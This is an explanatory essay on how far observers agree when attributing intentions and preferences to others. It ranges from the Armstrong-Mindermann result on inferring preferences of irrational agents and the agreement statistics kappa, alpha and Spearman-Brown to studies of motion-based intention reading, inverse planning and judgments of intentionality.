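# How far people agree when they attribute intentions and preferences to others

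## Why agreement between observers matters and how it is measured

An attribution is a judgment that someone else meant to do something, wants something, believes something, or has made a mistake. The person who makes the judgment is the observer, and the person it is about is the target. People make attributions all day, mostly without noticing, about colleagues, drivers, defendants and characters in films. Psychologists, legal scholars, linguists and computer scientists have measured how often observers of the same behavior make the same attribution.

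Two observers can attribute opposite intentions to the same act. Suppose Alice is playing Texas Hold'em poker against Bob. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Only the two remaining tens would beat her, and Bob has been betting as if he has them. Alice calls, and Bob turns over the tens and wins. One observer concludes that Alice wanted to win and called by mistake because she misjudged the hand. Another concludes that Alice is in love with Bob, read his confidence correctly, and called deliberately to flatter him by letting him win big.

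### What behavior leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. The poker hand, apart from the showdown, is their example. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring an agent's reward function from its actions. A reward function scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Most of these methods assume that the agent is rational, or rational with some random noise. But people's errors are systematic, and under that assumption a repeated mistake looks like a preference.

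Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption. They describe an agent by its policy, π, which lists what it would do in every situation. They attribute the policy to two hidden things, a reward function R and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so any difficulty in identifying p and R is not due to a shortage of data.

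Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy is enough to prove this. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Preferring simple explanations to complicated ones does not remove this result, which is surprising because it usually removes results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They build some absurd pairs that fit any agent. In one, Alice wants nothing and just behaves as she behaves. In another, she wants at each moment to do exactly what she does, so she is always perfectly rational. Each of these pairs adds only a few lines of code to the policy itself. Any pair that fits must contain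 enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy, and the absurd pairs are at or near the minimum length.

A more troubling case comes from reversing both the reward function and the planner that sensible people would accept as the truth about Alice. In the reversed pair, she wants the opposite of what everyone thought and is systematically terrible at getting it. The two reversals cancel, so this pair predicts exactly the same actions as the original. Its program is longer by only about two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity is not enough to choose between them. A machine that settled on the reversed pair would work toward what Alice most wants to avoid.

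Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones. A sensible account of a person has to describe biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and by how much in each case. This detail makes the account complicated, but not necessarily more complicated than the shortest program for the behavior. A person's real wants and failings might turn out to be that shortest program. The sign-flip result does not depend on the conjecture and needs only a programming language in which negation takes little code.

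Economists have faced a milder form of the problem for decades, in which even an observer who knows exactly how an agent plans cannot fully recover its reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the family of indistinguishable rewards as r(s,a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s). Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, β the discount on future rewards, and h any function of states. The extra terms add reward when the agent enters a state and subtract it when the agent leaves, so they cancel along any path and change no choice. Observing the agent in two environments that work differently enough removes this ambiguity and determines the reward up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity can persist however many environments the observer sees.

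Fixing one of the two unknowns by assumption does help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work on professional tennis players in which the researchers score winning the game as 1 and losing it as 0. With the reward fixed, they can infer from the serves what each player believes about the effect of different serving strategies. This works because everybody accepts that a professional wants to win, though nothing in the serves proves it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it separates what an agent wants from how it fails to get it, and no amount of behavior could establish it.

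### People as the source of the missing assumption

Ordinary observers quickly separate biases from preferences. Armstrong illustrates this in *Normative assumptions*, one of a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In experiments on anchoring, people who have just heard a high but irrelevant number offer more for a product than people who have heard a low one. Nearly everyone calls that a bias. If the seller instead insults some buyers and compliments others, and the complimented ones pay more, that looks half reasonable. If the whole exchange is broadcast to the world, paying more after a compliment looks entirely reasonable. In all three cases the price depends on something other than the product, but observers judge them differently because of their sense of what a person may sensibly care about. A commenter added that someone who enjoyed being anchored might rationally pay for the pleasure,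 and that people rule this out only because they know humans don't enjoy that kind of thing.

Armstrong proposes taking this knowledge from people, since they appear to share it. *Humans interpreting humans* lists statements that almost nobody would dispute. Somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. A drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. A friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Most of the people described would accept these statements too. Armstrong explains this agreement by natural selection's tendency to reuse what already exists. Humans all use much the same mental machinery to read one another, and they assess others with the machinery they use to assess themselves. Different people's models of Alice should therefore resemble each other and Alice's model of herself. He then adds a normative assumption: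 if H and G are both human, H's models of G's preferences and rationality are informative about G's actual preferences and rationality.

The theorem gives some support to the first half of this. Human observers face the same ambiguity as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann reason that if people's judgments correlate, they "must be using shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations". In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong concludes that inferring values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people already hold the necessary assumptions and nobody has to derive them from first principles.

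The proposal makes a philosophical problem depend partly on a measurement, because it is more useful the more human observers agree. Armstrong gives examples rather than figures, and the examples are easy. Observers can tell what the man throwing punches feels without a theory of mind. Alice's call at the poker table is harder to interpret, and most cases in which people want help inferring values are more like hers.

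Armstrong writes that the agreement "isn't perfect, but is much better than random", and that it varies between cultures, between individuals, and within one individual over time. He also expects the mental machinery people share for making these attributions to work only in typical situations, because it evolved for interpreting ordinary people doing ordinary things. He thinks it would begin to fail on humans who had modified themselves heavily, on artificial minds, or on mixtures of the two. He gives the example of a programmer who builds a clickbait detector by collecting articles that people click on without really wanting to read them, training a model, and adjusting it until the results look right. The programmer is attributing preferences to readers both when choosing the articles and when judging the results. Armstrong sees nothing wrong with that where other people would make the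 same attributions, but he warns that not everyone will, and that the detector may do badly on material unlike the examples.

The comments under *Figuring out what Alice wants* contain two objections that Armstrong did not fully answer. The first is that an observer's model of a target may be wrong. I may think you have one set of values when, given more time and information, I would conclude that you have another, and a machine that copies my present model copies the error. The second is that people's methods for reading each other are hidden in their heads just as their preferences are, so the theorem applies to the methods too. Armstrong conceded that extracting the methods is no easier, but proposed examining the internal procedures that produce behavior. Two versions of Alice might make the same call while running different procedures, one estimating from the cards that she will probably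 win, the other estimating from Bob's manner that she will probably lose. The theorem covers only what an agent does, so it does not rule out learning more from evidence about the procedure. Someone would still have to establish that the part of Alice's brain labeled "estimate of winning" really is one, and Armstrong himself put the neuroscience this would take mainly at the science-fiction end of the spectrum.

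### Whether a preference is a fact

A longer dispute, with the LessWrong commenter Veedrac, was about what observers are agreeing on. Veedrac began with a simple chess program that searches for the move with the highest score. If the scores are reversed and the program searches for the lowest one instead, it becomes anti-rational in Armstrong's terms. But if this reversed program runs on a computer that stores plus and minus signs the opposite way round, the same wires are active in the same pattern as when the original program runs on an ordinary machine. Veedrac concluded that this kind of rationality or anti-rationality is a property of the description, not of the machine.

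Armstrong could accept all of that but disagreed with Veedrac about what it implies about people. Veedrac held that the formal reward function is a map, and that two maps can be equally simple even when the territories they depict are not. A program that moves downhill on a height map is about as short as one that moves uphill on the inverted map, but a physical thing that goes down a real mountain can be far simpler than one that climbs the mountain's inverse. Similarly, misery and happiness differ in quality, so a creature that competently seeks good states might be simpler than one that incompetently seeks bad ones. In Veedrac's view, the theorem doesn't apply to physical people because it compares functions.

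Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that "agent A has preferences R" is a stance an observer takes toward A, not a fact about the world. He was adapting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats an object as a rational agent because doing so predicts what it will do. Humans take this stance toward each other by instinct, so it feels like part of the world. An angry Thor seemed to the Norse a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism would have, because human brains already have a concept of anger. A mind without that concept would not find the explanation simpler. Such a mind might predict human behavior perfectly and conclude that humans are fully rational, and Armstrong says it "would not be wrong."

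Veedrac replied by comparing preferences to temperature. People can assign numbers to temperatures in any way, even on a scale that runs backwards, but some things are still hotter than others. On this view, anyone who thinks Veedrac does not prefer a happy life to a life of agony is "factually wrong about the state of the world". Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in humans, but said this did not trouble him because humans can find them in one another. Veedrac then asked whether that would still hold for an outside observer who understood conscious experience completely. The theorem does not settle this question, because it deals only with policies.

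The dispute affects what agreement between observers can show. If Armstrong is right, the shared human reading largely defines what Alice's preferences are, and where observers disagree, there may be no further fact to get right. If Veedrac is right, agreement is evidence of her preferences, and everyone could agree and still be mistaken. Armstrong's own wording gives some support to both views. His normative assumption is that people's models are "informative" about a target's preferences, which suggests that the preferences exist independently of the models. But in the comments on the Alice post, he argues that how those models work is part of the definition of human values.

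### Agreeing with each other, with the target, and with the truth

Observer agreement, target agreement and accuracy are easy to confuse. Observer agreement is how far different observers make the same attribution to the same target. Target agreement is how far an observer's attribution matches what the target says or chooses. Accuracy is how far the attribution matches an independently fixed truth, such as a goal an experimenter gave the target beforehand.

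Agreement between observers, agreement with the target's own account, and accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose an experimenter hands Alice a card before the game that reads "lose this hand on purpose and don't let on". Of twenty observers, eighteen say that she wanted the pot and blundered, and two say that she lost on purpose. Two observers drawn at random will agree 81 percent of the time. After the hand, the experimenter's assistant asks Alice what she was trying to do. If she keeps up the pretense, 90 percent of the observers match her account, but only 10 percent are correct. If she tells the truth, agreement with her account drops to 10 percent as well, while agreement between observers stays the same.

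Artstein and Poesio also argue, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), that when people who label texts disagree, there is little hope that the labels are valid, since some of the labelers must be wrong or the categories must be unsuitable. But agreement does not guarantee validity, because two observers of the same event "may well share the same prejudice while still ...".

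Outside the laboratory there is usually no card to check an attribution against, so researchers rely on the target's word or on other observers. Targets lie, forget, and misjudge themselves, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. When researchers rely on other observers, agreement can stand in for accuracy, and some psychological tests score the most common answer as the correct one. For most everyday attributions, observer agreement is the only one of the three quantities that anybody can measure easily, so it is important to be clear about what the numbers mean.

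### The statistics

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of cases in which two randomly chosen observers give the same answer. With more than two observers, researchers calculate the share of matching answers among all pairs who judged each item, then average over items.

Observed agreement can be high by chance alone. Two people who pick each answer with equal probability will match half the time on a yes-or-no question and a third of the time when there are three options. Chance agreement is higher still when one answer is much more common than the others. If 95 percent of all answers are "yes", two observers who answer at random in those proportions will match on 90.5 percent of items, so an observed agreement of 90 percent is slightly worse than chance, as Artstein and Poesio note. In a later chapter on annotation, Artstein gives an extreme case, a text of more than 19,000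 words and symbols in which about 200 belong to the rare kind of passage that the annotators are looking for. Two annotators who each marked 200 words and symbols, with none in common, would still agree on 98 percent of the text.

Chance-corrected measures deal with this by subtraction. Write Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement one would expect by chance. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae),

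the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the observers actually achieved. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and negative values are worse than chance. In Artstein and Poesio's example two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both say "statement" for 20 of them and both say "request" for 50, so Ao is 0.70. One of them uses "statement" for 30 percent of the utterances and the other for 40 percent, which makes the chance of matching (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.54. Kappa is then 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. Seventy percent agreement has become roughly a third of the way from chance to perfection.

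Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For simple categories and plenty of data, alpha is close to kappa. It is useful because it works with any number of observers and with missing answers, and because researchers can count some disagreements as worse than others. For example, if observers must say whether a shove was deliberate, careless or accidental, a disagreement between "deliberate" and "accidental" can count fully and one between neighboring answers can count half. The researcher chooses the weights, and different weights give different alphas for the same data.

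When observers rate on a scale, say from 1 to 7 for how hostile the shove was, researchers often report a correlation instead. They correlate the ratings of each pair of observers across all the shoves and average the results. Call this average r. It describes how well one observer's ratings track another's. Many studies then report a different figure, the reliability of the average, which is how closely the mean rating of one group of observers would match the mean rating of another group of the same size. The Spearman-Brown formula, after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, links the two for groups of k observers:

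reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula follows from treating each rating as the sum of a part that all observers share and a part peculiar to the observer who gave it. The shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variation and the peculiar part for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging over k people leaves the variation from the shared part unchanged and divides the variation from the peculiar part by k. The shared fraction of the variation in the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges into the formula.

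Group size has a large effect on reliability. If the correlation between observers is 0.2, which is weak enough that any two differ most of the time, five observers give a reliability of 0.56, ten give 0.71, and 100 give 0.96. A study could accurately report 0.96 and still leave readers thinking that people see the same thing, although any single observer's ratings would correlate only about 0.44 with the average of 100 others. The 0.96 is relevant to someone who wants the view of a crowd, which averaging can give very precisely, while the 0.2 is relevant to someone who wants to know whether the next person will read Alice as the last one did. Averaging also preserves any prejudice that the observers share.

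### What 73 percent agreement could mean

Suppose observers choose between two answers, as annotators do when they judge which of two language model replies is better, and two observers picked at random agree on 73 percent of items. If both answers are equally common overall, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46. Very different groups of people could produce these figures.

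In one such group, every item has an answer that most people favor, and each observer independently gives it 84 percent of the time. Two observers agree when both give the favored answer or both give the other one, which happens 0.84² + 0.16² = 73 percent of the time. The majority among five observers gives the favored answer on about 97 percent of items, and among eleven on more than 99 percent. If the favored answer is also the right one, a small panel's majority vote is nearly always right.

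In another group, 46 percent of the items are so clear that everybody gives the same answer, and on the remaining 54 percent every observer chooses between two answers at random. Pairwise agreement is 0.46 + (0.54 × 0.5), again 73 percent. Adding observers doesn't make the answers to the random items more reliable, because a panel of a thousand will produce a majority on nearly all of them, and a second panel will produce the opposite majority half the time.

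In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman developed this second model and showed that under it kappa estimates the share of clear items, which is why 0.46 appears twice. They had some evidence for the coin tosses, because annotators in their metaphor project withdrew some of their marks when they went back to their work after four to eight weeks. They call the model a simplification, since there may be several degrees of difficulty and people may also make mistakes on easy items.

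With two observers per item the two groups look identical. With five, they separate:

| | Independent slips, 16% each | 46% clear, 54% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 73% | 73% |
| Kappa, balanced answers | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| All five agree | 42% of items | 49% of items |
| Four against one | 40% | 17% |
| Three against two | 18% | 34% |
| Two panels of five reach the same majority | 94% | 73% |

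The average is equally reliable in both groups. For balanced two-way answers, a kappa of 0.46 is also a correlation of 0.46, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.99 for the average of 100 observers. For the coin-toss items, the averages reliably show that opinion is evenly split.

People may also form two blocs, with 84 percent always giving one answer, 16 percent always giving the other, and nobody making slips or guessing at random. Pairwise agreement is again 73 percent, and new panels of five drawn at random split exactly as in the left-hand column. A researcher could tell that the minority is consistent only by following the same observers from item to item. A vote then shows which bloc is larger, and calling the outcome 97 percent right assumes that the larger bloc is correct.

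Most statistical models for combining votes have assumed that each item has one correct label. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) traces how these models developed. It starts with a model that treats all annotators as equally reliable, which amounts to giving each an equal vote. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model estimates separate error rates for each annotator, and later versions allow some items to be harder than others. *NUTMEG* (2025) identifies the assumption of one correct label as common to earlier Bayesian models, and its tests include a majority and a minority population whose true answers differ on some items. As the share of such items rises, the traditional models still recover the majority's answers accurately but recover the minority's less and less accurately.

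### How high is high enough

Published studies usually translate kappa into words. The most popular scale comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons read images of broken shoulders, gives its bands as "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80, and "almost perfect" above that. The study calls these categories arbitrary. According to the review *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, Landis and Koch also called them arbitrary and offered them as a benchmark for the example in their own paper, but most studies in diagnostic imaging use them anyway. Computational linguists tend to discard a data set as unreliable if its kappa is below about 0.67, so they would probably reject one with a kappa of 0.46, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch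 scale.

Kappa also changes with how common each answer is, even if observers agree equally often. If 80 percent of all answers in the example had been "yes", chance agreement would be 68 percent, and the same 73 percent pairwise agreement would give a kappa of 0.16, which counts as slight. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore warns that kappa values cannot be compared reliably across studies.

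Clearing a threshold also does not guarantee that the agreed answers are sound. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman compare two cases. In the first, two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, for a kappa of 0.8. Under the coin-toss model, as many as 125 of those 900 agreements could be due to chance (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). In the second, five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items and split on the others, for a kappa of about 0.64, just under the linguists' threshold. Five coins seldom land the same way, so at the same level of confidence, no more than about 5 percent of the 660 agreements are due to chance.

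## Reading goals from the movement of simple shapes

Psychologists often study attributions with films of moving shapes, because every observer sees the same behavior and nobody can rely on faces, speech or reputation. Heider and Simmel made a film for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) that researchers still use. They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and photographed them frame by frame around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door.

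The film lasts about two and a half minutes. The large triangle goes into the rectangle, which Heider and Simmel call the house, and shuts the door. The small triangle and the disc arrive. The large triangle comes out and hits the small one repeatedly while the disc slips inside. The large triangle then goes in after the disc and follows it from corner to corner until the small triangle opens the door and the disc gets out. The pair shut the large triangle in. It gets out, chases them twice around the house and, once they have left, breaks the walls. Heider and Simmel apologized for using words like these, but thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow.

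### Agreeing that there is a goal, and agreeing which

Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to "write down what happened in the picture". Thirty-three described living beings, nearly always people, though two viewers saw birds. All 33 reported that the triangles fought, that the large one was trying to get out of the house, and that it chased the other two shapes. Nineteen told a connected story. The one remaining viewer described the film almost entirely in geometric terms but eventually called the large triangle "he".

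A second group of 36 women had instructions to treat the shapes as people, so their agreement on that point means nothing. They also answered ten questions about the story, and here the amount of agreement varied a great deal:

| Question | Most common kind of answer | Share of viewers |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of person is the large triangle? | Aggressive, a bully | 97% |
| Why did it break the house? | Anger that the others had escaped | 94% |
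| Why did the disc go into the house? | Fear, or to find shelter | 92% |
| What did the large triangle do when the two were inside? | Chased, cornered or attacked the disc | 75% |
| Why did the two triangles fight? | Two men were fighting over a woman | 50% |
| What kind of person is the small triangle? | Brave, defiant | 47% |

Some of these questions were leading, since a viewer who is asked why the triangles fought learns that they did. But the questions left the cause of the fight open, and viewers disagreed about it. Eighteen described two men fighting over a woman, and 11 said the large triangle was simply a bully. Three described the triangles fighting over the disc without any romance, and two thought the smaller shapes had provoked the large one by teasing it. One viewer saw a dispute over who owned the house, and another saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home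 late. From these counts, two viewers drawn at random would give the same kind of cause about 34 percent of the time.

A third group of 44 women watched the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories differed so much that Heider and Simmel did not try to count them. One viewer saw Man struggling with Evil and Fate, another a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another a husband and wife quarreling over a child. In the reversed film, the two smaller shapes travel around the house behind the large triangle. Of the nine viewers who said clearly who was responsible for this movement, four thought the smaller shapes were chasing the large triangle and five thought it was leading them. Those who saw a chase described the large triangle as timid, cowardly, cautious or guilty of something. One who saw it leading described it as a good businessman showing the others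 a house he wanted to sell.

Viewers of the forward and reversed films agreed almost completely that the shapes had goals, but their agreement on which goals ranged from nearly complete to very low. Heider and Simmel attributed this difference to the events surrounding each movement. A disc's path into a rectangle does not reveal a motive by itself, but if a fight is going on outside, most people conclude that the disc is hiding. The forward film contains many more such clues than the reversed film.

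### Shapes with real intentions behind them

Heider and Simmel did not try to measure whether their viewers were right, and could not have, because cardboard shapes have no intentions. Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, had people control the shapes. Two players in Berlin sat in separate rooms, and each used a mouse to steer an arrowhead around an otherwise empty screen. Before each trial, the experimenters assigned them one of six kinds of interaction, which made it possible to measure the accuracy of viewers' judgments: chasing, courting, following, guarding, fighting or playing.

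Twelve other German-speaking adults then watched 24 of the recordings, each 40 seconds long, and picked one of the six labels for each. They chose correctly 75 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 17 percent. They recognized chasing most often (88 percent), then courting (85), following (79), fighting (69), playing (65) and guarding (63). They mistook guarding for playing a quarter of the time and sometimes mistook following for chasing, but they never confused chasing with courting.

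Barrett and colleagues scored accuracy, but their table of errors allows a rough estimate of observer agreement. If the observers made their mistakes independently, two of them would have picked the same label about 61 percent of the time, a kappa of about 0.53. They would have agreed more often if particular recordings misled many people in the same way.

Because the players and observers all came from Berlin, Barrett and colleagues worried that they might share local conventions about how a chase or a fight looks, picked up from the same cartoons or motorways. They therefore took a simpler version of the test to the Shuar, who live by hunting and gardening in the Amazon basin of Ecuador. The 20-second clips showed only chasing, fighting, following and playing, and observers chose between the right label and one wrong one. Twenty-three Shuar adults scored 79 percent and 40 German adults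 scored 80 percent. The Shuar had almost no experience with computers, and many were surprised to see dots moving on a screen. Both groups also made similar mistakes, wrongly choosing "playing" more than any other label. On the same test, German three-year-olds did no better than chance, while four-year-olds scored 64 percent and five-year-olds 63 percent.

This is good evidence that people in very different societies can interpret some kinds of movement in the same way, though it comes from only two societies and four broad categories. The scores are also less impressive than the 75 percent on six options, because an observer who recognized the intention in 60 percent of clips and guessed between two options for the rest would score 80 percent on average.

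These figures are best treated as an upper bound on how well people read intentions from movement. The players were trying to be understood. A third person watched each game live and guessed the label, and each correct guess earned all three of them one Deutschmark, then worth about 50 US cents. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that one could view this as a communication task. They also chose their 24 recordings from 240, keeping the four in each category that earlier judges had read most accurately. In their previous version of the experiment, where they told players how to move and didn't pay them for success, observers were right only 49 percent of the time. The observers also picked from a list that always contained the right answer, while Heider and Simmel's viewers had no such list. In ordinary life, people rarely move to show a stranger what they intend, and they sometimes move to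 hide it.

### Working backwards from an efficient path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, offer a mathematical account of how an observer gets from a path to a goal. The observer assumes that the target moves more or less efficiently toward whatever it wants, then asks which goal would make the observed path efficient. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

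The left side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. The first term on the right is the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted this way, and the second is how plausible the goal was beforehand. The symbol ∝ means that the observer rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. In the model, an agent usually takes the most efficient route but sometimes a less efficient one, and a number β sets how strongly it prefers the most efficient.

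For example, suppose an agent on a small grid can move one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Goal B is six squares to its right, and goal A is two squares above B. A wall two squares high stands halfway between the agent and B, with its bottom square missing. The agent goes over the top of the wall. That route takes 10 steps to B, compared with 6 through the gap, while reaching A takes 8 steps by either route.

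A simplified calculation treats this as one choice between two routes, weights each route by e^(−β × steps), and sets β to 0.5. An agent that wanted B would climb over the wall with probability e^(−5) / (e^(−5) + e^(−3)), or 0.12. An agent that wanted A would do so with probability 0.50. If the two goals were equally probable beforehand, seeing the agent climb over raises the probability of A to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.12), or 0.81. Without the gap, an agent has to climb over the wall whichever goal it wants, so the same movement leaves the probability of A at 0.50.

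People in the experiments reasoned in much the same way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of an "alien" moving through a larger grid with three goals marked A, B and C, and stopped each animation partway to ask how likely each goal was. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B when the alien went around a wall with a gap in it, but rated the two about equally when the wall was solid. If the alien then turned toward B, people quickly switched to B, which a model with a single fixed goal could not reproduce. The predictions of a version in which goals occasionally change correlated 0.97 with people's average ratings. In a second experiment, 16 people saw more of the path before judging what the alien had wanted at an earlier point, and the correlation was 0.95.

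These correlations are not decisive evidence for inverse planning, because the crude rule that the alien wants whatever it has just moved toward reached 0.96 and 0.91. On most paths, the two give nearly the same answers. Better evidence comes from the few paths where the latest step fits two goals equally well and only an earlier detour favors one of them. On those paths, people took the detour into account, which the crude rule cannot do.

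In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the model to agents who may be mistaken about the world. A hungry student walks past a Korean food truck and around a building, sees a Lebanese truck parked on the far side, and turns back to the Korean one. Observers infer that he wanted Mexican food most and expected to find the Mexican truck there, although it never appears in the scene. Across 73 scenarios, the model's inferences correlated with observers' average ratings at 0.91 for what the student wanted and 0.78 for what he had believed. In another experiment, people used an agent's path to infer the locations of food carts that only the agent could see, and the model's inferences again correlated with theirs at 0.91.

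### What a correlation with the average leaves open

All of these figures compare a model with an average, which can be reliable even if the people behind it differ a good deal. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much they could differ. Even a perfect model of what observers share cannot correlate with their average by more than the square root of that average's reliability. Each published correlation therefore implies a minimum for the correlation between two individual observers:

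| What people judged | People averaged | Model's correlation with the average | Minimum correlation between two individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alien's goal, during the path | 16 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| The alien's earlier goal, in retrospect | 16 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| What the student wanted | 16 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| What the student had believed | 16 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Where the hidden food carts were | 176 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

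The true correlations between individuals may be much higher than these minimums, and probably are for paths as clear as the student's. But with 176 people in the average, a correlation of 0.91 gives almost no information about whether any two of them agree.

Inverse planning also assumes that the agent being watched plans well apart from random slips, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. People seem to make the same assumption when they watch someone walk to lunch, and they may well be right to. The 2017 experiment did not test what people do when the assumption fails, because the researchers excluded five of the original 78 scenarios from the analysis as inconsistent with a rational agent. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may also make the assumption when others plan badly, and so "over-attribute rationality to ourselves and others".

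### Movements that nobody selected for clarity

For years psychologists tested autistic people's understanding of other minds with animations of two triangles, scoring how well a viewer's description matched what the maker had meant to show. Autistic viewers tended to score lower, and researchers took this as a sign of a deficit. But the makers were usually non-autistic experimenters. In a British study, Edey and colleagues had autistic and non-autistic adults make the animations, and found that non-autistic viewers had trouble interpreting the ones autistic people made.

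In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic in each country. Each person moved two triangles across a touchscreen to depict arguing, surprising, teasing, following, searching and dancing. Some months later they rated 144 animations from all four groups, scoring each of the six words from 0 to 100. Accuracy was the score for the intended word minus the average score for the other five.

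In Britain, non-autistic observers were about 7 points less accurate with autistic people's animations of arguing, surprising and teasing than with non-autistic people's, though the interval around that estimate includes zero. Across all six words, the gap was 8.6 points and the interval excluded zero. The gap was similar for words like "following", so it may have more to do with reading movement than with understanding minds. Autistic observers in Britain did about equally well with both groups' animations. In Japan there was no gap in either direction. Schuster and colleagues consider several explanations, including that autistic adults in Japan may have learned to imitate how others move, and that people there may get practice at this kind of task from a culture full of animated characters.

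The British result complicates the idea that people all read movement the same way. If the maker's intention counts as the truth, an observer's accuracy depends partly on who made the movement, and an observer who looks poor at reading intentions with one set of makers may look as good as anyone with another. Accuracy was also modest in absolute terms. British observers judging animations from the other group scored the intended word only about 15 points above the average of the other words. In Japan the difference was between 32 and 38 points.

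Goals can be even harder to read from real hand movements. In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) filmed four actors reaching for a cup, either to drink from it or to move it. The actors moved at their own pace, and hats hid their eyes. Each clip stopped just before the cup left the table, and observers had to predict the next action. In the laboratory, 30 people had a median score of 50.8 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. In a larger online experiment, the average was 46.9 percent.

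That second score is about three standard errors below chance. Half of the clips led to drinking and half to moving the cup, so people who were guessing should have averaged 50 percent even if they tended to answer "drink". Some clips may therefore have misled many observers in the same direction. If so, the observers agreed with each other somewhat more than chance would predict, while being slightly less accurate than if they had guessed.

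Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) had concluded more optimistically, in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, that observers can detect an intention from certain features of a simple hand movement. The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. According to Rutkowska and colleagues, Cavallo's observers could tell grasping a bottle to drink from grasping it to pour only when they saw a subset of movements chosen as the most typical of each intention, not the full range recorded. Rutkowska's team did not measure the movements in their own clips, so they could not say whether the actors' hands gave no clue or the observers missed it. They suggest that movement may be more useful when people also know the actor or the situation.

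## Judging whether an act was done on purpose, in daily life and in criminal law

In many experiments, people read about an act and judge whether the person meant to do it. The written description can supply the situation, which observers have to guess when they watch a film of moving shapes or hands. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe ran an influential study of this kind in 1997, which Malle and Nelson (2003) describe in *Judging Mens Rea*. Participants rated 20 behaviors on a scale from 0 ("not at all" intentional) to 7 ("completely"). Two raters' scores correlated 0.64 on average, and one rater's scores correlated 0.80 on average with those of the rest of the group. The group's average ratings had a reliability of 0.99.

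The figures 0.64, 0.80 and 0.99 all describe the same amount of agreement, but only 0.64 measures how closely two individuals agree. Under the assumptions of the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of 0.64 between individuals implies a correlation of 0.80 between one person and the average of a large group, and a reliability of 0.99 for the average of about 40 people.

Raters can disagree a good deal even when their scores correlate at 0.64, because the correlation depends on how varied the behaviors are. Suppose half the behaviors on a list are obvious accidents and half are obviously deliberate. If raters score each accident at random from 0 to 3 and each deliberate act at random from 4 to 7, their scores will correlate at about 0.76, although they agree only on which acts were deliberate. The correlation would probably be much lower for a list made up entirely of doubtful cases. Correlations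 also ignore differences in overall level, so two people's scores correlate perfectly if one person scores every behavior two points higher than the other.

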